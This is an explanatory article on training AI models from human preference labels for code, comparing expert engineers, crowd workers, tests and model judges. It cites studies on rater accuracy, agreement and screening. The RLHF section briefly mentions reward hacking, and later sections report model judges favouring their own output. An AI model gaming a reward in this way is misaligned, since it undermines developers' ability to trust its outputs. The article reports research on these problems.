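# Expert engineering feedback as training data for AI models: quality, bias and comparison with crowd labels

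## How a model learns from human judgements of engineering work

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements about which of several outputs is best. When the output is code, a proof or a system design, the judgement can come from a skilled engineer, from a crowd worker (whom the developer recruits through an online platform without requiring expertise in the field), or from tests and proofs, which record an engineer's judgement in writing. These sources differ in cost and fail in different ways.

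Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the last n items of a list, and a model writes two versions. One is tidy:

```python
def last_items(items: list, n: int) -> list:
    """Return the last n items of a list."""
    return items[-n:]
```

The other is plain:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    start = len(items) - n
    if start < 0:
        start = 0
    return items[start:]
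```

The tidy version has type annotations, one line of documentation and one line of logic, and it gives the right answer for every n from 1 upwards. When n is 0, it returns the whole list instead of an empty one, because minus zero is zero and so the slice starts at the beginning of the list. The plain version correctly returns an empty list.

A person, called a rater, reads both versions and picks one. The pick is a label, and the two versions with their label make up a preference pair. An expert rater, one with training or work experience in the field, has a fair chance of remembering how Python treats a slice from minus zero. A rater who goes by appearance, or who runs both versions once with n = 2, will probably pick the tidy one. Plenty of working programmers would miss the bug too, so the example does not settle whom to hire.

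The usual way of training on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote example answers, which gave the system a starting point. They then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last phase, the main model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the main model towards higher scores. This phase used no new human labels, so the raters' judgements, including their mistakes, could reach the main model only through the scores. OpenAI also added a penalty for drifting far from the starting point, to guard against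 over-optimising the reward model. Without some such guard, a model may find bad outputs that score well, which is one form of reward hacking.

Some newer methods do without the separate scorer. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that Direct Preference Optimization trains the main model directly on the preference data. These methods still use the same labels, including their mistakes.

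### From a label to a score

The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that people also use to rate sports teams from match results. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two outputs, then

```
P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small, on average, over all the labelled pairs:

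```
loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)
```

The loss is large when the reward model gave the higher score to the output that the rater rejected.

Suppose the reward model initially scores the tidy function slightly higher than the alternative, at 1.20 against 0.80. One training step on one label moves the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the option that the label rejected. With a step size of 0.5, the results are as follows.

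| | Score of tidy version | Score of plain version | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 1.20 | 0.80 | 40% |
| After a correct label (plain is better) | 0.90 | 1.10 | 55% |
| After a wrong label (tidy is better) | 1.40 | 0.60 | 31% |

The correct label moves each score by 0.30 and the wrong one by only 0.20, because the model already leaned towards the wrong answer. In a real reward model, the step changes millions or billions of shared weights rather than two separate scores, so a label on this pair also shifts the scores of other functions that have documentation lines or type annotations, by amounts that nobody has chosen. The label does not record the rater's reason, so a rater who picked the plain version because of the n = 0 case supplies the same training data as one who picked it out of dislike for type annotations.

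A reward model can learn to predict its raters' choices very well in this way. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers talk with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at each turn. For reward models trained only on the helpfulness data, the formula's probabilities closely matched how often workers chose the higher-scoring response. But models that predicted crowd workers' choices well still favoured inaccurate answers on some items. In one hand-written test about American presidential elections, the reward models strongly preferred a fluent answer that got details of the Electoral College subtly wrong to a better one that admitted ignorance. The researchers add that people wrote both answers, whereas the training data contained only model-written text, which may explain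 part of the failure. The tidy function with the bug at zero is a similar case, because it also looks good but contains an error.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Raters sometimes make mistakes because they are tired or click the wrong button. Mistakes that don't lean in any particular direction are called random error, and combining labels from independent raters reduces their effect. If each rater picks the correct function 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three raters and 90% with nine.

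Suppose instead that 70% of the available raters never think of n = 0 and choose the tidy version for its looks. This is systematic bias, a tendency that raters share. A majority vote of three raters is now right only 22% of the time, and a vote of nine only 10%, so buying more labels makes the result worse. A developer who sees only a 70 to 30 split in the labels cannot tell which situation produced it without an outside check, such as a test at n = 0. How much either kind of error harms the reward model depends on how many labels it affects and how the developer combines them.

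Bai and colleagues report a clear example of an error that workers shared. They told their workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest responses, but the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, though they could have found this out with a single click. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, so the way they set the task may be partly to blame. More workers given the same instructions would presumably have made the same choice.

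The correct label for an item is often unknown, so studies tend to report agreement, which is how often raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and they cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other at the same rate. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers, based on some 320 comparisons that they suspected were an unusually poor sample.

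Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people who toss coins over a two-way choice will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. Take two raters who each judge the same 100 pairs of functions, one tidy and one plain in every pair:

| | Rater 2 picks tidy | Rater 2 picks plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks tidy | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1 picks plain | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

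They agree on 80 pairs. But each picks the tidy version 80% of the time, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would still both pick tidy on 64% of pairs and both pick plain on 4%, a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they actually fill:

```
kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the raters had used both answers equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Because kappa depends on how often raters use each answer, as well as on how often they agree, no cut-off for a "good" kappa is generally accepted, though this is only one of the reasons. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement was 50%.

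Agreement and kappa don't measure accuracy. If the plain function was the correct one in all 100 pairs, each of the two raters was right 20 times. If both had given the opposite label every time, each would have been right 80 times, with the same agreement and kappa. Low agreement does prove that at least one rater made mistakes, provided that the question has one right answer.

### What engineers' work can supply as labels

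Programmers routinely check each other's work through code review. A developer proposes a change to a shared code base (a pull request), other engineers read it line by line, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the code, decides whether to merge it. A reviewer of the tidy function might write "returns everything when n is 0", and the author might then replace the last line. This exchange provides several labels: a written comment, an edit, a pass or fail from the merge decision, and an implied preference for the later version over the earlier one. The comment also records the reason, which a bare choice would not. Engineers produce all of this in their normal work, though not with a reward model in mind.

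Formal verification replaces the human reader with a computer-checked proof. Someone first writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Here, the specification is that for every list and every n from 0 up to the list's length, the result consists of exactly the final n items. The plain function can be proved to meet this specification, but the tidy function cannot, because it fails when n = 0. The label is a pass or a fail, and a pass does not depend on how carefully anyone read the code. It does depend on human judgement in writing the specification. If the writer had started at n = 1, the tidy function would also have passed. Failure to find a proof does not by itself show that the program is wrong, because the search may have missed one.

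A design judgement concerns which parts of a system to separate, what each part should expose to the others, and which kinds of future change to make easy. Even the small function raises design questions, such as whether a negative n should produce an error, and whether the code base needs the function at all when one line could replace it. Tests cannot settle these questions, and the answers depend heavily on what happens to the code over the following years. A rater can express a design judgement by choosing between two designs, giving a score, writing criticism or redrawing the design. Two competent engineers may disagree without either being mistaken.

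The form of the label also affects how much one rater's opinion counts. Ouyang and colleagues used 1-to-7 scores and yes-or-no questions to evaluate outputs, but trained the reward model on rankings of four to nine outputs. A ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, which are far from independent because they come from one person in one sitting. When the researchers shuffled such pairs as if they were separate items, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to keep the pairs from each ranking together as one unit.

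### Facts and wishes

Calling the label for the tidy function "wrong", as above, assumes that the rater was judging correctness. The rater may have taken "which is better?" to mean "which would you rather have in your code base?", and preferred a clear one-line function with one case still to fix to four lines of index arithmetic. In that case the label is an accurate record of that preference.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that labels can play. Raters may apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Their labels may serve as evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or wants. Or raters may have authority, as representatives of a wider public, to decide what the system should do. Coyne's examples are mostly about harmful or offensive text, but the consequences also apply to code. When a label is evidence about a fact, expertise qualifies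 a rater, and agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of quality. When labels represent the wishes of a varied population, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn, and removing dissenting raters discards that information. When raters stand in for the designers, the designers may overrule them at will.

Coyne places Ouyang and colleagues under the designers' view, since they wrote the instructions, chose raters partly for agreement with themselves and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne counts Bai and colleagues as collecting evidence, but this seems less certain because they let workers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, which could equally describe a survey of what workers like. The uncertainty supports Coyne's complaint that vague instructions leave each rater to guess which question to answer, so the labels mix answers to different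 questions. Coyne proposes splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and treating each according to its kind. For the two functions, that would mean asking which one returns the right items for every permitted n and, separately, which one the rater would rather maintain.

The second answer will vary between employers. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models built around a particular application and its policies are tied to the organisation that developed them. A reward model trained on one company's coding preferences therefore does not measure how good code is elsewhere.

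### From contractors to specialists

Before developers trained text generators on human preferences, they often used word overlap with a reference text as the reward. Gehrmann recounts that models learned to produce disfluent text that scored well on this measure. Developers began using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 for game playing and robotics, and had applied it to text summaries by 2020.

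The 2022 systems learned from raters who were not selected for programming skill. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after screening them for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and ability to identify harmful content. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and chose people for the quality of their writing. At one stage roughly twenty workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data, so any habit they shared would have systematically biased the whole set. Requests about code were also very rare in OpenAI's training data. Even so, Anthropic's researchers found that RLHF on ordinary conversation raised the programming scores of models already trained on code, presumably because the models became better at following instructions.

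Recruitment has since moved towards people who know the field. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes how data companies such as Scale AI, Toloka and Turing are replacing low-cost workers with specialists, including software engineers, who write and solve demanding tasks. According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), Mercor, Surge AI and similar firms recruit engineers, bankers, lawyers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and such platforms were also placing engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models. Laboratories that pay this much expect specialists' judgement to be worth more than a crowd worker's, but whether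 it is, and on which tasks, has to be measured.

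## How engineers, crowd workers and models score when the right answer is known

Measuring a rater's accuracy requires a way to find the right answer that doesn't depend on raters. This is often possible for small pieces of code, because running two versions can show which one fails or is slower. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues tested 18 software developers this way in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024).

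The dataset contains 1,219 pairs of Python answers, each with one answer that was better by an outside measure. In 660 pairs, one answer was a human-written solution and the other was a model's solution that had failed a large set of tests. In 352 pairs, both answers worked, but one needed fewer processor instructions on a demanding input. The other 207 pairs concerned security. In these, a static analyser (a program that scans source code for dangerous patterns without running it) had flagged one version as vulnerable and accepted the other, a repair written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

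Three developers judged every pair, and the majority view counted. A tie earned half a point, the average score for a coin toss. Liu and colleagues describe the developers as generalists. Two thirds had a computer science degree, nearly all had programmed for more than two years, and fewer than half rated their own Python as advanced.

### What the ties hide

The reported scores, which give half credit for ties, were 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, so most of the security score is half credit. On correctness, ties made up 18.8% of pairs and contributed 9.4 points. The other 75.5 points came from the 81.2% of pairs where the developers picked one answer over the other, which means they chose correctly in 93% of those pairs.

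| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Tie | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Right choice | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| Wrong choice | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy on decided pairs | 93% | 78% | 87% |

The developers' results look better on security than on efficiency. On security, they rarely preferred the vulnerable version and mostly saw no difference. On efficiency, they usually chose one version, and were wrong on one pair in five.

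The relevant figure depends on how ties are treated. Someone training a model who discards them would keep about 54 of the 207 security pairs, with about 47 (87%) labelled correctly. That data set is fairly clean but very small. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 87% runs from about 76% to 94%. The decided pairs were probably easier, so 87% is not a good estimate of how accurate the developers would have been if forced to choose every time. The half-credit score is a better estimate, provided they would have guessed at random on the ties. For someone who wants raters to catch vulnerabilities, a tie counts as a missed vulnerability.

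Efficiency labels are more worrying for training, because the wrong choices stay in the data and look like the rest. Code's speed is hard to judge reliably by reading it. Liu and colleagues cite Python's built-in counting function, which runs as optimised C code and is much faster than a hand-written loop that seems just as direct. One of the AI models they tested chose the loop. When the code can be run on a realistic input, measuring its speed is safer than asking a person or a model to judge it.

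The developers also rated their confidence and never chose "low". They chose "very high" for 32% of correctness judgements, 19% of security judgements and 11% of efficiency judgements, and "high" for the rest. Liu and colleagues were surprised that developers were more confident about security than efficiency but scored 15 points lower on security. Most of this mismatch disappears when ties are excluded, because accuracy on decided pairs follows the same order as confidence, with correctness highest, then security, then efficiency. But three categories are limited evidence, and the comparison does not show whether an individual developer's confidence predicts their accuracy.

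The developers called almost three quarters of the security pairs equal without ever reporting low confidence, which suggests that they did not suspect they had missed a flaw. Stated confidence would therefore be a poor way to identify the pairs that need a security specialist.

One task asked for a count of certain lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked the "lower-case" requirement. In another, one version failed only when the input was zero, and the developers could not tell the two versions apart. In a security pair, the unsafe version passed a command through the operating system's shell, where text from an attacker could run as a separate command, while the safe version started the program directly. All three developers chose the unsafe version, so a majority vote did not correct the error.

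Developers took 7.8 minutes per judgement on average, about 7 for correctness and 9 for each of the other two categories. Three developers therefore spent a combined 23.4 minutes on a typical pair, which Liu and colleagues price at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. Few engineers would work for that wage, and at $100 an hour the same pair would cost $39. Each usable security label took about an hour and three quarters of developer time, at nine minutes per judgement, because so few security pairs produced one.

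Another 309 pairs had no outside measure, and the developers chose the answer they would rather use. Only 145 pairs were left after the researchers removed ties and conflicting choices.

### What running the code adds

*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared developers who only read code with developers who wrote and ran tests for it. Both groups decided whether a Python function fully met the request in a search query. The queries came from Bing users, and many were vague or misspelt.

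Three developers with three to five years of professional experience established the right answers for 1,000 pairs of query and function by writing and running test programs, then labelling each pair based on the results. They settled disagreements by discussion. Python experts who judged the same pairs without test programs were right 89.1% of the time. Three AI models of the period scored between 86.3% and 88.3% without running any code, too close to the experts for this sample to separate them. An agent built on one of those models, DeepSeek-V3, scored 93.9%. It labelled the clear cases directly. For the unclear third, it wrote and ran a test program, repairing it if it crashed, before labelling the pair.

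The researchers tested versions of the agent with different steps included to see which ones mattered. When it wrote tests without running them, it scored 85.2%, which is worse than the plain model. Running the tests raised the score only to 85.4%. The score rose to 93.9% when the agent could also install missing libraries and fix other errors that stopped its tests from working. Tests that haven't been run successfully seem to help very little, or even lower the score.

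Test programs also helped human experts agree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.60 for experts without test programs and 0.82 for experts with them. Experts took 34 minutes per pair with test programs and 8 minutes without.

The comparison probably favours the agent somewhat, because the right answers themselves came from test programs. But Gong and colleagues examined ten of the agent's apparent mistakes and attributed three to errors in the human labels. The agent was weaker outside Python, where it scored 85% in PHP, 82% in Go and 80% in Java, though it beat the plain model by 8 to 12 points in each.

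These results suggest that expertise matters less when the only question is whether a function does what somebody asked. A careful rater who runs the code may do better than an expert who only reads it. But writing a good test still takes skill, and maintainers can have sound reasons to reject code that passes every test.

### Model judges

People who build AI models increasingly use model judges, which are AI models that give verdicts in place of human raters. Liu and colleagues reported that the best model judge in 2024 scored 68.9% on correctness, well below the human developers. Several model judges scored above 97% on the security pairs that the developers mostly called ties. These scores are now of historical interest only, because current models are far stronger.

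The kinds of mistake may be more lasting. The 2024 models tended to invent faults in correct code, or to focus on one line and lose track of what the whole function did. In one pair, about extending a word into a palindrome, two leading models made false claims about how the correct version worked and rejected it, while the developers chose correctly. When the developers made mistakes, they had mostly overlooked a requirement or a boundary case. Where people and models fail in different ways, having both judge a pair can catch more errors than doubling the number of either.

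Surface features can mislead a model judge as well. Liu and colleagues trained small models to choose the better of two pieces of code, using examples with the comments removed. When the test pairs kept their comments, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another. Training on commented code lowered overall accuracy further. They suggest that faulty code comes with comments that make it look good. They did not run this experiment on the developers, so it does not show whether a line of documentation would sway an engineer similarly.

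A second model judge may add less than a second human judge would. Gehrmann had language models check whether summaries were faithful to news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 89% of items, while human raters agreed on 73%. But the language models in the experiment matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, and two judges with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 60% of items. So either the two models shared most of their errors, which would be a systematic bias, or many of the human labels were wrong.

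Model judges may also favour their own work. Liu and colleagues asked a small Llama model to review its own code, and it found nothing worth fixing in 27% of cases. A Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters found nothing worth fixing in 18% of the small model's answers. Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of self-preference, but a weaker reviewer would also miss more faults in any code.

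Earlier studies that Liu and colleagues cite found the same tendency. If current models share it, an engineer's answer would start at a disadvantage wherever a model writes candidate answers and the same model, or a closely related one, labels them, even though the engineer's answer may well be better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

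### Experts and crowd workers on the same items

None of this yet compares experts with crowd workers. The best-known comparisons come from work on language, and they point in different directions.

In *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?*, Snow and colleagues (2008) gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk five tasks that experts had already labelled, such as rating the emotion in a headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The crowd agreed well with the experts on all five. For the emotion ratings, about four crowd labels were as good as one expert label.

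*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) found a much larger gap in translation. Professional translators ranked leading translation systems quite differently from the crowd workers whose ratings an annual competition had relied on, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The translators also followed a more demanding procedure, marking individual errors with the whole document in view, so the difference was not due to expertise alone.

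The MultiPref data set contains the kind of labels that train reward models. It holds 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, with labels from 227 raters, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Each pair has two labels from ordinary crowd workers and two from experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these raters favoured different answers on about 39% of pairs, even after excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Their weighted kappa, an agreement score that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27, compared with 0.39 in another preference data set, HelpSteer2.

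*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert labels with crowd labels. The two experts on a pair disagreed half the time, so a single "expert label" often depends on which expert got the item. To avoid this problem, Jha looked only at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

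Expertise may not explain the 9.2%. Jha ran the same analysis on a second data set, MT-Bench, where the two groups were the researchers who built it and the experts they recruited. Those groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items, almost the same rate, with no ordinary crowd workers involved. Perhaps any two groups of raters would differ this much. One could test this by measuring how often two separate pairs of crowd workers, each pair in full agreement, contradict each other.

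MultiPref also has no independent check, like a failed test, to compare its labels against, so it can show that the choice of raters changes the labels but not that the experts' labels are better.

The disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages, and both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Jha thinks this was partly luck, because one neighbouring pair of chatbots was less than a percentage point apart. Jha estimates that changing the group would reorder a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual labels, so Jha expects the disagreements on individual items to affect it, but did not train one to test this.

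Jha also asked three open-weight models to judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 7, 5 and 4 percentage points. This may be because their makers had trained them on crowd labels, though this is a guess. A developer who uses such a model as a cheap substitute for experts might get judgments closer to a crowd worker's. A more basic problem was that the models reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the two answers.

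### Engineers and crowd workers on the same code

No published study appears to have given the same pairs of code to professional engineers and to crowd workers hired without any programming requirement. The closest is an experiment on finding bugs, reported in *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (Adriano and van der Hoek, 2016). It recruited all participants through Mechanical Turk, asked them their profession, and gave them a short programming test with a pass mark of three out of five. The pass rate was 57% among those who called themselves professional developers and 35% among the others.

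The 497 people who passed and completed some work then answered questions about eight Java functions, each with one known bug. A typical question was whether a particular loop might be related to a reported failure. Twenty people answered each question and rated its difficulty.

| Share of answers that were correct | Easiest questions (1) | Middling (3) | Hardest (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional developers | 82% | 68% | 69% |
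| Hobbyists | 76% | 67% | 63% |
| Graduate students | 92% | 54% | 53% |
| Undergraduates | 83% | 67% | 31% |

The differences between professions were small. On questions that workers rated easy, the professionals did no better than the students. On questions rated hardest, the professionals were right more than twice as often as the undergraduates, but only slightly more often than the hobbyists. Each worker rated difficulty individually, so the "hardest" questions differed between groups and the table is suggestive at best.

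The test score separated good workers from bad ones rather better than profession did. When the whole crowd marked a question as pointing at a bug, it was right 79% of the time. For workers with a perfect test score, their marks were right 94% of the time, and they found about the same share of the questions that actually pointed at bugs.

The experiment is weak evidence that engineers are no better than a crowd. Everyone in it had passed a programming test that most people who took it failed. The professionals were self-described and willing to work for a dollar a task, and two in five of those who took the test failed it. The bugs were also simple enough to fit inside a single function. The experiment does support testing raters' skill directly, because self-reported job titles were a poor substitute.

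For crowd workers without such screening, the language studies are the only guide, and their findings apply unevenly to code. Almost any fluent reader can judge the emotion in a headline, so the mistakes made by Snow and colleagues' workers were mostly random and cancelled out. People who cannot program have little to judge code by except how it looks, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and there is no reason to expect that combining the judgments of four or even forty of them would match one engineer's.

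Translation is a closer match to code. A crowd worker who sees a smooth sentence may miss that it means the wrong thing, much as a rater may miss a bug in a tidy function. But raters can often run code, and for questions of correctness this probably removes much of the gap that Freitag and colleagues found. The gap is likely to remain where running the code reveals little, as with many security flaws. Even hiring engineers may not be enough in those cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that judging security may require specialist knowledge, but they did not have security specialists judge their pairs.

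## Choosing the raters and the question they answer

A developer who wants engineers as raters needs a verifiable entry requirement. This could be a degree, years of work, fluency in the programming language, familiarity with the code base or a specialism such as security, but each qualifies a rater for different questions. For the bug in the tidy function, regular use of Python may be enough. Only someone who has worked in the code base will know that it already has a function for the last n items, which means neither new version should be added. If one version passes user input to the operating system's shell, the best rater is probably someone whose job is to find such flaws.

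Years of experience are the easiest qualification to ask about, but they are a limited guide to skill. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Bergersen and colleagues in which 65 professional developers solved 19 Java tasks over two days. The link between experience and measured skill was strongest in the first year of programming and disappeared after about four years. Requiring ten years of experience may still bring in raters with better judgement about design, which tasks of 10 to 45 minutes hardly measure. For spotting bugs in short functions, though, it probably shrinks the pool for little gain.

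### Testing whether applicants can program

Applicants' descriptions of their own skills can be badly wrong. For an earlier survey, members of the same team recruited 129 people through the survey company Qualtrics, all of whom said they could program. When asked for the output of a few lines of code that printed "hello world" backwards, only 33 answered correctly. Some of the others may have been honest, since people who use Excel or edit websites can reasonably consider that programming.

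Danilova and colleagues then looked for questions that programmers can answer quickly and other people cannot answer by guessing. They tried 16 questions on 50 programmers, including students and professionals, and on 100 people recruited as non-programmers. About a third of the people recruited as non-programmers reported some programming experience. The table shows seven of the questions.

| Question | Programmers correct | Non-programmers correct |
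|---|---|---|
| What does this code return? ("hello world" backwards) | 94% | 7% |
| What is the parameter of this function? | 100% | 13% |
| Which value suits a Boolean? | 100% | 25% |
| What does a compiler do? | 100% | 33% |
| How would you fix this "index out of range" error? | 76% | 9% |
| Which of these are valid hexadecimal numbers? | 70% | 6% |
| Which of these obscure languages have you used? (nearly all invented) | 98% | 91% |

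The hexadecimal question screens out almost every non-programmer, but it would also screen out three in ten programmers. Hardly anyone claimed to know the invented languages, perhaps because these participants had nothing to gain by bluffing. When the researchers gave the questions to 52 members of the Clickworker platform who listed programming as a skill, 42% fell short of the researchers' recommended standard.

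Such a test checks only for basic programming knowledge. Knowing what a Boolean is does not prepare anyone to find a security flaw, so a developer who needs raters with that skill has to test for it separately. The study also suggests checking any new test by paying people who cannot program to try to pass it. Danilova and colleagues offered them 2 euros for each correct answer.

AI assistants have since made these tests much easier to cheat on. In *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers*, Serafini, Otto and colleagues (2024) recommended six questions that took under three minutes, excluded 99.47% of non-programmers and kept 94.83% of programmers. If 1,000 people applied and 42% of them could not program, as on Clickworker, these questions would admit about 550 programmers and two non-programmers.

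That resistance lasted about two years. Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* that ChatGPT can now answer the static visual questions that earlier tests relied on. They tried video and audio questions that reveal the key information step by step under a strict time limit. If an assistant helped even half of the 420 non-programmers pass the older test, those non-programmers would make up more than a quarter of the people admitted.

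Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, found that current screening techniques are vulnerable to fraud by AI models, bots and organised survey farms. They advise researchers who pay respondents to invite only developers they already know to be real. They add that screening questions can unfairly exclude developers who gave considered answers. Their paper concerns surveys, but labelling work is nearly always paid and attracts the same fraudsters. Recruiting through employers, or from contributors to known open-source projects, looks safer than relying on a screening quiz.

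### Specialists at scale

NVIDIA ran the largest openly described effort to recruit engineers as raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 40,476 labelled pairs of chatbot answers, including 8,857 about code in 14 programming languages. Scale AI supplied the raters for code and required them to have work experience in software engineering. Raters for science questions needed a relevant degree, and the requirements for general questions were lower. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use AI models.

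Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, but they calculated it after cleaning the data. For each pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if those three lay more than two steps apart. Weighted kappa after this cleaning was 0.897 for code, 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science and 0.857 for languages other than English.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same two cleaning steps raised kappa from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 in an earlier NVIDIA data set. The near-identical figures for code and general questions are therefore weak evidence of whether engineers agree with each other more than other raters do.

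Keeping the closest three labels can also remove the one person who was right. Suppose five raters compare the two `last_items` functions, with negative numbers favouring the tidy version:

```
four raters who miss the bug:       −2, −2, −2, −1
one rater who tries n = 0:          +3
the three closest labels:           −2, −2, −2
final label:                        −2  (tidy version better)
```

The data set would record perfect agreement on the wrong answer. The method works when raters' errors are random, but it does harm when most raters make the same mistake, and experts are hired to correct such shared mistakes.

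A separate problem is that NVIDIA asked raters to give code one overall verdict, covering correctness, whether it had enough comments, whether it followed established style, and everything else. A customer might reasonably want all of these, but combining them builds a preference for tidy-looking code into the label. The reward model is then trained with no record of whether a version won because it worked or because it had comments.

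Wang and colleagues point out that leading AI companies still recruit specialists, but this is no better evidence of the specialists' value than vendors' claims about expert data. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on the RM-Bench test. But the new data set was also four times as large as its predecessor and covered harder subjects, and nobody had non-specialists label the same pairs for comparison.

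### Paying more and asking better

For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts recruited through Surge AI $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images. The experts covered mathematics and 30 college subjects. If each judgement took 7.8 minutes, as Liu and colleagues measured for code, three judgements of one item would cost almost $100.

In pilot rounds, all three raters agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some had marked answers down over details that no one could determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to ask for major errors and major omissions, with examples of each, and unanimous agreement rose to 75%. When three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so pairs of raters agreed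 on average about 74% of the time before the change and 83% after it.

There was no control group, so practice or easier items may explain part of the gain. Even so, the raters were at first no more consistent than the contractors OpenAI used in 2022, who agreed about 73% of the time on a different task. High pay had not made up for an unclear question, and rewriting a page of instructions costs very little.

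For mathematics and the college subjects, the researchers gave experts model solutions that ended in the correct answer and asked whether the reasoning was also sound. The experts found flaws that a check of final answers would have missed, and the researchers discarded about 40% of the examples as a result. Code that passes its tests for the wrong reason is a close parallel, but the experts did not judge any code. The labels for the benchmark's 582 coding items came from existing data sets and an automatic comparison of images.

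### A choice, a score or an explanation

A rater can choose between two outputs, score each one, write a critique, mark the faulty lines or edit the code. Most of these formats have never been compared on the same material. HelpSteer2-Preference is an exception, because its raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities and then chose between the two.

The choices mostly followed the scores, with a correlation of 0.90. They added detail when two answers had the same helpfulness score, since raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of those cases. Scores also show how good each answer is, which a choice does not. A rater who gives two functions 1 and 2 has recorded that both are bad, whereas "B is better" could equally describe two excellent functions.

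Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label from HelpSteer2-Preference, starting from the same Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 items that each have a known better answer.

| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
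| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

```
loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)
```

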